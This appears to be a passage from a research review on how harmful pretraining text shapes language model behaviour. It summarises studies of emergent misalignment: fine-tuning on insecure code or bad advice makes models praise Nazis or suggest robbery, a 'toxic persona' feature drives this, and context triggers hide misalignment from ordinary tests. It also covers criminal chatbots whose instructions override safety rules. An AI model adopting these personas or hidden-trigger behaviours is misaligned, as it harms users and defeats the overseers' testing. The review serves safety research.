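Filtering alone made the model behave slightly worse. Maini and colleagues think the model saw too few harmful patterns to learn how to respond to them. The filter was also so strict that it dropped even pages with a score of 1, and the general loss of variety may have hurt the model. A rise of five points is only modest evidence that filtering does harm, but it counts against the idea that filtering is enough.

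A language model rewrote pages with scores of 1 to 3 to explain why their content is harmful. For example, it turned a page about a postcard of a lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains the history to a child. It turned the most harmful pages into dialogues in which one speaker politely refuses the other's harmful request, and later also into articles about the ethics of such requests. The researchers also marked harmful passages with a special tag during pretraining. When the trained model wrote an answer, a search method avoided continuations that the tag was likely to follow. This reduced the success rate to about 8%.

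*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by largely the same team, supports part of this. The team trained some models only on safe pages and switched others, at different points, to a mix that included rewritten pages and refusals. With ordinary text generation, the base models trained only on safe pages were the least safe. The safest were those that began with safe pages and got the rewritten material after 20% or 60% of training. These results support adding harmful material with explanations to safe text. They don't show whether safe text alone is worse than ordinary web text, because the study didn't include a model trained on unfiltered text.

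*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether the harmful pages themselves are useful. The researchers inserted short first-person comments into about 10% of their training documents. Harmful documents made up half of that share by token count. Each comment judged the text before it against a written list of values. Models with 3 billion parameters that trained on the comments from the start followed those values better than models trained on unfiltered or filtered text. On moral dilemmas unlike the training examples, they chose the risky option about 18 percentage points less often than the unfiltered model.

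In a smaller experiment, the researchers kept the comments but stopped the model from learning to predict the harmful documents around them. This version did little better on the test of whether it followed the values than a model trained without comments. The comments seem to have worked best when the model also learned from the text they criticised, though the evidence for this comes from one variant with 1.7 billion parameters. Minder and colleagues also gave all their models post-training in the same style as the comments, which favours the models already trained on that style. With ordinary post-training, their advantage on the dilemmas mostly disappeared.

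Rewriting has limits too. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on invented links between drugs and their effects, so that they could control everything it learned. They kept warnings that a drug causes heart failure, for example, but removed all text that went from an effect to a drug that causes it, such as an answer to someone asking how to cause heart failure. When they asked the model such questions and wrote the first word of its reply, it gave the harmful answer 30.6% of the time, because it could reverse the warnings.

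In that world, rewriting did worse than filtering, leaving a success rate of 43.0%. The rewritten text described the effect as dangerous but probably still helped the model connect it to the drug. Removing every mention of harmful effects nearly eliminated the problem, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73% to 54%. Adding regular safety judgements to the filtered text reduced the success rate to 7.6% without this loss of accuracy.

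The two results on rewriting are compatible if rewriting a page can make a model more willing to refuse while leaving the dangerous facts in place. That also fits the work of O'Brien and colleagues, who filtered training data to remove a model's knowledge about biological threats, not to change its disposition. A developer might reasonably remove working instructions for a weapon but keep an account, with context, of how a fraud harmed its victims.

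### Text about how AIs behave

The strongest evidence that pretraining text can shift a model's choices comes from research on text about AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens each. They trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they used a keyword list to remove most discussion of AI, including stories about evil machines, which affected about 9% of the documents. They trained two more on the ordinary text plus artificial documents, about 1% of the total, about AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs in these documents behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

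The researchers tested the models on 4,174 scenarios, each with a good and a bad option. In one, an AI designs its own successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own goals. Articles and similar sources supplied 2,671 of the scenarios, and the artificial documents described situations like these. The other 1,503 came from textbooks. The researchers wrote no documents for these, so the results on them show whether the effect spreads to new situations.

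| Pretraining text | Bad option chosen, article scenarios | Bad option chosen, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples reduced bad choices by 36 percentage points on the article scenarios, while removing AI discussion reduced them by 14. This comparison favours the good examples, because the researchers wrote thousands of documents around each article scenario, while the filter removed real web pages that were mostly about other things. The filter also removed favourable discussion of AI. But the gap was similar on the textbook scenarios, which suggests that the good examples taught the model more than the answers to particular questions.

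Bad examples had much less effect, raising the rate from 45% to 51% on the article scenarios and not at all on the others. A model that picked at random would choose the bad option half the time, so the ordinary model and the one with bad examples were both close to chance. The ordinary model's 45% is therefore weak evidence of a bad disposition, but a rate of 9% clearly shows a preference for the good option.

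Post-training reduced these differences but didn't remove them. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the bad option 34% of the time on the article scenarios, compared with 9% for the model trained with good examples. As in the 4chan experiment, the model trained with bad examples ended up behaving better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest the same explanation, that early exposure makes a behaviour easier for post-training to correct. But when they added bad examples only near the end of pretraining, some of the harm survived post-training.

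The tests are simple choices between two written options, and the models were too weak for realistic tasks that require many steps and tools. The researchers could afford only one training run for each condition. Still, the effect of the good examples is large and consistent enough that these limits are unlikely to explain it.

### What carries over to text by criminals?

Tice and colleagues changed what the training text said about AI assistants, then asked a model to act as one. A thief's forum post about stolen cards describes a person's behaviour without connecting it to AI. Learning that some people steal may therefore have little effect on how a model acts as an assistant.

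Criminal text could still have an indirect effect. Minder and colleagues discuss the idea that post-training assembles the assistant from many human voices in the corpus, in which case criminals' voices might contribute something. But one attempt to produce bad behaviour from ordinary human writing mostly failed. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated internal features linked to harmful characters, and found stories of villains, domination and harmful power. Fine-tuning models on these pages didn't reliably make them behave badly in general, although fine-tuning them on artificial questions and answers with the same content did.

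The form of the text seems to matter as well as its subject. Most forum threads are conversations among people, although a beginner's question followed by an expert's reply looks somewhat like an exchange with an assistant. Vetter and colleagues used fine-tuning, so they can't rule out a slower effect from much larger amounts of such writing in pretraining.

Posts from criminal forums are also probably a far smaller share of a typical corpus than the artificial AI documents, which made up about 1% of the training text. But timing can compensate for a small share. When Tice and colleagues added good examples only in a short final stage, the examples made up about 0.1% of all the training text. After post-training, that model chose the bad option 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that had good examples throughout. Forum posts scattered through a web corpus wouldn't have the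 advantage of coming last.

Some writing about crime does describe AIs, such as news reports about criminal chatbots and advertisements for them, which present an AI that writes phishing emails or malware for anyone who pays. If Tice and colleagues' explanation is right, such pages might affect an assistant more, per word, than posts in which criminals talk about themselves. Nobody appears to have tested this.

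The 4chan result may not apply directly to criminal text either, because abuse and crime differ. A model could learn from criminal forums to treat fraud as ordinary business without becoming any ruder, and Perspective API, like the toxicity filters developers use, would probably miss the change. The general lesson about post-training is more likely to apply, since developers already train assistants to refuse requests for malware and fraud. It is less clear whether refusal training would change a habit such as treating victims' losses as unimportant.

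### Models trained on such text deliberately

DarkBERT is the best-known model trained on dark-web text. Jin, Jang and colleagues (2023) collected about 6.1 million pages through the Tor network and continued training RoBERTa, an existing language model, on 5.83 GB of English text from these pages. They trained a second version on a cleaned copy of the text, after removing duplicates, balancing the subjects, and removing or masking sensitive details.

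Researchers built DarkBERT to help investigators, and tested it by sorting pages by type of activity and finding sites where ransomware gangs publish stolen files. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100. On the cleaned pages, DarkBERT scored 84.1 at finding the leak sites, compared with 44.3 for RoBERTa and 70.8 for the better of two versions of BERT. At sorting pages, where the other models already did well, it beat RoBERTa by only about one point. The DarkBERT versions trained on raw and cleaned text sorted pages about equally well, so hiding people's details seems to have reduced performance little.

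The DarkBERT study confirms that a model can learn the vocabulary and habits of dark-web writing well enough to recognise them. It doesn't show whether DarkBERT has a criminal disposition. Models of its kind fill in missing words and classify text, but they don't hold conversations or carry out tasks, so there is hardly any behaviour to observe.

According to *Automated Trolling*, the YouTuber and machine-learning researcher Yannic Kilcher made GPT-4chan by further training a publicly available language model on more than 134 million posts from 4chan's politics board. He then let bots use the model to post on the same board. Its posts read much like those of the board's members, and Kilcher called the model "good, in a terrible sense".

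That is to be expected from a model that had just been trained on 4chan and was continuing 4chan threads, with no later training to make it a polite assistant. Li and colleagues mixed posts from the same published collection with a larger amount of clean text, then applied post-training. Their models became less toxic than models trained only on clean text, so GPT-4chan is weak evidence of how a small share of such text affects a finished assistant.

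Kilcher also described the model as "significantly better" than similar models at giving truthful replies, but admitted that the result might reflect a flaw in the benchmark (Fortune, 2022). The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, describes the improvement as slight. The benchmark, TruthfulQA, asks multiple-choice questions about popular misconceptions. A model trained on text by people who distrust almost everything may do well on it simply by rejecting common beliefs.

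Criminal chatbots may have had no special training on crime, so they may not be good evidence of what such training does. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) collected 16,106 listings from three underground forums and found 32 that concerned uncensored language models, meaning models without the usual refusals. Of these, 62.5% advertised finished applications. The sellers of one, WormGPT, said it ran on the open model GPT-J. In most of the other listings, forum members explained how to set up such a model on one's own computer.

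Other sellers reportedly repackage a commercial model with standing instructions that get it to ignore its safety rules. Buyers can't easily tell which kind they have, and a seller's description of the training data is advertising. GPT-J may write a phishing email on request simply because it never had the safety training that teaches modern assistants to refuse. Researchers can't use these products to measure the effect of criminal text unless they know what the models trained on and compare them with versions trained on something else.

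## Do models learn a criminal character that later training can bring out?

A model may learn from its pretraining data how a swindler or a bully writes and still behave well as an assistant, because post-training taught it to write as a different character. If so, further training might bring the other characters back. The main evidence comes from research on emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples leads to broad bad behaviour.

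### The same code with and without a good reason

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each followed by an answer that contained a security flaw. The users hadn't asked for insecure code, and the answers didn't mention the flaws. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected. In reply to questions unrelated to programming, it also praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and argued for enslaving humans.

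The researchers also trained two comparison models, and neither became broadly misaligned. One learned from secure answers to the same requests. The other learned from the same insecure answers, but the users asked for insecure code and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class.

The code alone doesn't seem to have made the model malicious, because the teaching version didn't have that effect. Betley and colleagues suggested that the difference lay in what the answers implied about whoever wrote them. Someone who slips flaws into a stranger's program probably has a bad motive, whereas a teacher's request gives an innocent reason for supplying flawed code.

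Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, looked for this difference in the training process. For each example, Giordani calculated the gradient, which gives the direction in which training on that example would change the model's parameters, and compared pairs of gradients by their cosine similarity:

cos(g₁, g₂) = (g₁ · g₂) / (|g₁| × |g₂|)

The result is 1 if two gradients point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. Gradients from the same dataset were often similar, while those from different datasets were often unrelated or opposed, even though the code was identical. So the wording of a request can change what a model learns from the answer. But Giordani subtracted the average before comparing the gradients, which can make two groups look opposed when they differ only modestly. The comparison also can't show whether the model was responding to intent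 or to some other difference in wording.

By the same logic, a model might learn different things from an exploit in a security tester's manual and the same exploit in a thread where the buyer plans a robbery. But most vulnerable code in web corpora comes from programmers who made honest mistakes.

Giving a good reason for the material doesn't always prevent misalignment either. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) repeated the teaching experiment with GPT-4.1. The model answered ordinary questions well, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the researchers added a note saying the material was for a class and for legitimate purposes only. With GPT-4o, the figure was 0.3%.

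### OpenAI's "toxic persona" feature

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI showed in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that the effect isn't limited to code. They had GPT-4o write wrong answers to questions in eight fields, such as health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned a model on each set. All the models became broadly misaligned. When a user wanted to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

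Reinforcement learning in which a grader rewarded wrong answers produced a similar result. A reward is only a number, so it contains far less information about how to be malicious than thousands of written examples would. This suggests the model was drawing on something bad it had already learned.

To find it, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a program that describes a model's internal state h as a sum of a few directions from a very long list:

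h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

Each direction d is called a feature, and a is how active it is. OpenAI's list had 2.1 million features, of which 64 were active for any one token. The team built the list from GPT-4o's base model as it processed pretraining text, on the assumption that the important concepts form at that stage. They then worked in four steps:

1. They ran 44 test questions through the model before and after fine-tuning and calculated the average activity of every feature.
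2. They ranked the features by how much their activity had risen and kept the top 1,000.
3. They steered the model with each one (h′ = h + αd, where a positive α turns the feature up and a negative α turns it down). Ten features had the strongest effect on misalignment.
4. They looked up the web text and chat transcripts that activated those ten most.

The strongest feature was the "toxic persona" one. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and turning it down suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Its activity rose more in every misaligned model than in any of the well-behaved ones. In web text, it was most active on quotes from morally questionable characters, and in chats, on prompts that tell a model to play someone with no rules.

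The web passages that Wang and colleagues reproduce for this feature include wartime pilots joking about their attacks, a mocking history of Texas and a news story about an award for sexist remarks, so it would be wrong to call it a criminal feature. Most of the other nine features concern sarcasm or fiction. The passages come from an open collection of web text, not the pretraining text used to build the feature list, so they illustrate what activates the feature but may have had no part in creating it.

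Their explanation is that a model learns many characters in pretraining, some of them bad, and that fine-tuning on wrong answers strengthens the characters who would give such answers. The model then starts to show those characters' other habits too. References to a "bad boy" persona appeared in the written reasoning of some of the reasoning models.

The model failed the tests only when bad answers made up a large share of the fine-tuning data, about 25% for health advice and 75% for code. But the toxic persona feature had already become more active at 5%. Fewer than 200 examples of secure code were enough to reduce the misaligned answers to almost none.

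### Mistakes that people wrote

A model had written all those wrong answers. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues trained models on text written by people: vulnerable functions from public code projects, wrong solutions to maths problems, and a set of questions and answers that were broken or violated OpenAI's content rules. Some of these models gave misaligned answers, but they also rambled. Among the models that stayed coherent, fewer than 1% of answers were misaligned, whichever dataset they were trained on.

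The toxic persona feature was hardly active in these models, and the flawed datasets did little more damage than sound ones of the same kind. A model trained on harmless Python functions advised a user to urinate on their own lawn to assert dominance over a neighbour, and this answer counted as misaligned. OpenAI thinks some of the models' garbled and coarse output happened to look malicious to the grader. When GPT-4o lightly reworded the human answers before training, the models rambled less and were less misaligned.

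Real vulnerable code therefore doesn't seem to bring out the bad character that deliberately insecure synthetic code does. Most of the programmers who wrote the real code presumably meant no harm, so the result is much weaker evidence about text by people who did. OpenAI's team doesn't rule out that more clearly malicious human text could cause emergent misalignment.

### Villains in a million web pages

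Vetter and colleagues came closest to testing this when they searched for web pages that activate such features. They first fine-tuned four open models, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, on 5,400 subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security. Between 17% and 35% of the models' answers to general questions were then misaligned. The researchers also trained a well-behaved version of each model on good answers in the same field. Comparing the two versions cancels out features that become active merely because the text is about, say, medicine.

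They picked 126 features by hand from those that differed most between the twins, and steered with each. Twenty-five made a well-behaved model misaligned, which randomly chosen features almost never did. The strongest, in Gemma 3, is active on requests that the model play an evil or uncensored assistant. Turning it up made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with 35% after the most effective harmful fine-tuning. Others in the 25 are active on grand declarations of power, abusive control in relationships, or heists and assassinations. None of the descriptions mentions fraud, hacking or malware.

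The researchers then ran a million Common Crawl pages from Dolma 3 through the models, taking equal numbers from 24 subjects. They scored each page y by a feature's average activity over its n tokens:

Z_i(y) = (1/n) × Σ a_i(y_t)

A page scores high only if most of it deals with the theme, so a long forum thread with one paragraph about blackmail would rank low.

The researchers found a few recurring kinds of page among the top thousand for each feature. Some were about villains, often on fan sites or in role-play. Others were about domination and what the researchers call harmful agency, including first-person accounts of abuse and reports by vigilantes who presented their violence as self-defence. The top pages for the sarcasm and rule-breaking features covered all sorts of subjects but shared a mocking tone or an interest in getting round restrictions. Most of the top pages were blogs,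 opinion pieces or descriptions of fictional characters.

The patterns they describe don't include criminal forums, but the sample may still have included criminal text. If 0.2% to 0.3% of web pages promote hacking, as Mendu and colleagues' labels suggest, a million random pages would include two or three thousand such pages. These features apparently respond more strongly to fictional villains than to hacking pages. Some of the accounts of abuse were presumably written by victims, so a developer who filtered out the top pages would lose those too.

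### Documents compared with questions and answers

For the fine-tuning test, Vetter and colleagues chose one feature each from Gemma 3, Gemma 2 and Llama. They took the top 50,000 pages for each, had language models score them for quality and harmfulness, and kept the best 1,000. A model also wrote a question for each page, with the page serving as the answer.

One version of the data kept the human text and removed only web clutter. For another, GPT-4o-mini wrote a new question and answer inspired by each page. The researchers also made both versions from random pages. The table gives results for 1,000 examples at the highest learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model.

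| Fine-tuning text | Gemma 3: misaligned | Gemma 3: incoherent | Gemma 2: misaligned | Gemma 2: incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text, top pages | 4.6% | 32.1% | 2.3% | 73.3% |
| Human text, random pages | 1.7% | 37.1% | 3.8% | 66.3% |
| Synthetic pairs, top pages | 10.4% | 9.6% | 6.3% | 16.3% |
| Synthetic pairs, random pages | 4.0% | 8.8% | 3.8% | 9.2% |

The 4.6% was the highest rate from any human-written set of top pages. Only fairly coherent answers could count as misaligned, so heavy incoherence lowers the rate. Among Gemma 3's coherent answers, the rate was about 6.7% with human text and 11.5% with synthetic pairs, a smaller gap than in the table. The human-written top pages did more harm than random pages on Gemma 3, but less on Gemma 2 and Llama.

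With synthetic pairs, the subject did matter. Across both Gemma models and two learning rates, the odds of a misaligned answer were 2.3 times as high with pairs from the top pages as with pairs from random ones. The researchers give a 95% range of 1.5 to 3.5, but warn that the real uncertainty is greater because the answers were repeated replies to the same eight questions, and they fine-tuned each model only once or twice under the same conditions.

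The two sets of pages also differed in that the researchers kept only the most harmful of the 50,000 top pages but did not filter the random pages this way. Pages chosen for harmfulness alone, without reference to persona features, might have had as large an effect.

The effect of the synthetic pairs didn't depend on one model's quirks. Training Gemma 2 on pairs based on Gemma 3's feature, at a lower learning rate, made 10.8% of its answers misaligned. Vetter and colleagues suggest that the character already exists from pretraining and that such pairs attach it to the role of assistant. A web page doesn't look like an assistant's answer, so training on it mostly teaches the model to write web pages.

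If that is right, a thief's original forum posts would have little effect on an assistant, but they could have more if a developer used a model to rewrite them as questions and answers in the thief's voice. Rewriting isn't harmful in itself, since Maini and colleagues rewrote pages to criticise the harm the pages described, and the models trained on them became safer.

Unlike the human text, the synthetic pairs were written by a model and took the form of direct answers. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that form matters. When the same bad content was presented as code instead of ordinary advice, misalignment dropped by an average of 52.5%. But both versions were an assistant's replies, so a more direct test would use questions and answers written by people.

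### Why the link to web pages is only a correlation

A page that strongly activates a feature may not have helped create it. For example, a model could learn about villains from novels, but its feature for villains might later activate most strongly on fan sites.

Vetter and colleagues checked that the pages and features were related. When they fine-tuned models on each feature's top 1,000 pages, the feature became more active in 21 of 23 cases. But the features existed before this fine-tuning, so the check can't show which text produced them.

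The million pages are also a stand-in for the four models' training data, which the developers haven't published. Vetter and colleagues couldn't afford to test for a cause by pretraining models with and without such pages. Tice and colleagues did change the text about AI in their models' pretraining data, and the models were still susceptible to emergent misalignment.

### Is there really a single bad character?

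Giordani thinks that models give harmful answers because fine-tuning wears away the good behaviour that post-training added, and that fine-tuning adds nothing new. In tests on a Qwen model, the version fine-tuned on insecure code assigned harmful replies about the same probability as the base model did, while the ordinary assistant assigned them a much lower one.

That can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. It had a few narrow problems at first, but became broadly misaligned only after training on bad advice. Both explanations may still be partly right, because a base model can write as any character in its training data. Under either explanation, the bad behaviour comes from what the model learned in pretraining.

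Li, Dai and colleagues object to the idea of a character at all. They measured how far each of 822 test prompts was from the fine-tuning data, using the original model's internal activity:

distance = 1 − cos(prompt, average training prompt)

The closer a prompt was to the training data, the more malicious the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The rank correlation between distance from the training data and maliciousness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Instructing a model to act as an evil character produced no such pattern, so fine-tuning seems to do something different from switching characters. The correlation was calculated on averages of up to 20 prompts, which makes the relationship look stronger than it would for single prompts.

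They also compared the internal directions that separated misaligned answers from good ones. In one model, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice were similar (0.77), but those for bad medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned. If a single "evil" direction caused the misalignment in both cases, removing it should have made that model less misaligned.

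### Misalignment that ordinary tests miss

Dubiński and colleagues also found that bad behaviour can depend heavily on the situation. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of the insecure code and helpful answers to ordinary chat questions. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to the usual test questions were misaligned. That rose to 25.0% when they told the model to put its answer inside a piece of Python code. With only 20% insecure code in the mixture, 22.3% of the answers inside Python code were still misaligned.

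In another test, they trained models on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. When 20% of the training recipes were poisoned, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

After training on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful answers, GPT-4o still gave misaligned answers 0.4% of the time under the Python instruction. That rate is low, but it is about ten times the rate without the instruction, so OpenAI's quick cure may be slightly less complete than it looked.

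Criminal text in a corpus is always diluted with ordinary text, so a developer worried about its effects would want to test the model with requests that resemble posts on a fraud forum, as well as with general questions. None of these studies ran such a test. Dubiński and colleagues still found the effect when insecure code was 5% of a small fine-tuning set, but criminal text is a far smaller share of a pretraining corpus.

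### When does the effect appear?

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code. They trained each version twice, with different random starting points. Only two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became significantly more misaligned than their secure-code versions in both runs. Three others did so in one of the two runs. The researchers also tested GPT-4o, which showed the original effect.

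The two consistent cases were very large models, with 671 billion and 235 billion parameters. Across all 13 models, larger ones tended to show a stronger effect (a correlation of 0.67), though the correlation depends mainly on the few models above 200 billion parameters.

The misalignment usually appeared late, after a model had nearly finished learning to write insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model every few training steps, and the last copy that wasn't significantly misaligned had, on average, already learned 93% of the task. They couldn't save copies of GPT-4o, but training it at a much lower learning rate removed about three-quarters of the misalignment.

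Their title describes the results for insecure code better than those for bad advice. When they trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned, and stopping training early never prevented this without losing more than a tenth of the task performance. Medical advice is more similar to the test, which includes prompts about human safety. This similarity also explains how Vetter and colleagues got high rates of misalignment from small models, since they too used harmful answers in fields such as medicine.

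In pretraining, a model doesn't usually keep training on a narrow set of criminal text after learning to predict that text. If the effect depends on such overtraining, scattered forum posts are less likely to cause it. This is only an inference, because none of these experiments involved pretraining.

### Which bad examples do the damage?

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, traced misalignment to individual fine-tuning examples. They estimated how much the behaviour would change if one example counted slightly more:

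influence of example m = −∇φ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ_m

Here φ measures the misaligned behaviour, ℓ_m is the model's loss on the example, and ∇ is the gradient of each. H describes how the training loss curves around the finished model, which lets researchers estimate the effect without retraining.

They then checked the estimates by retraining, which wasn't feasible for Vetter and colleagues' web pages. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on wrong career advice gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Removing the most influential fifth of the examples lowered the rate to about 40%, removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%, and removing a random fifth hardly changed it.

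The most influential examples weren't simply the ones that looked most harmful. When Paulo and colleagues removed the fifth of examples that the safety classifier WildGuard rated most harmful, the rate didn't change significantly. Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic reported in October 2026 that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

The most influential examples also differed between models, though they overlapped enough for one model's scores to be somewhat useful for another. A developer therefore can't assume that a list of dangerous documents made with one model will work for another. The study covers only fine-tuning data, so it doesn't show which web pages gave the models their bad characters.

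### How far to trust the percentages

Researchers usually use a language model to judge which answers count as misaligned. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, had different judges score the same answers and varied the cut-off for counting an answer as misaligned. The misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. The gap between 10.4% and 4.0% in the web-page experiment is still meaningful because the same judge scored both sets of answers, but neither figure is comparable to a rate from another study.

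They also fine-tuned a small Llama model on odd but harmless text. Of its coherent answers, 5.9% were misaligned after training on unpopular tastes in art and music, and 4.5% after training on toilet humour. Vetter and colleagues' best result with human-written pages is in the same range, so it can be explained without assuming that the model learned a criminal character.

The measured rate also depends on the choice of questions. Betley and colleagues' well-known rate of 20% came from eight questions that they chose after the fact because the answers were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein note that the rate was 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. Vetter and colleagues used the same eight questions as Betley and colleagues.

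*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) proposes a stricter definition of emergent misalignment, under which the prompts and the bad content must both fall outside the subject of the fine-tuning data, and the model must not simply have become less capable. A model fine-tuned on insecure code that then praises Nazis clearly meets the first two conditions. A model fine-tuned on synthetic answers about villains and domination is harder to judge, because one of the eight questions is about gender roles and another is about what the model would wish for at any cost, and a domineering answer to either may be close to its fine-tuning data.
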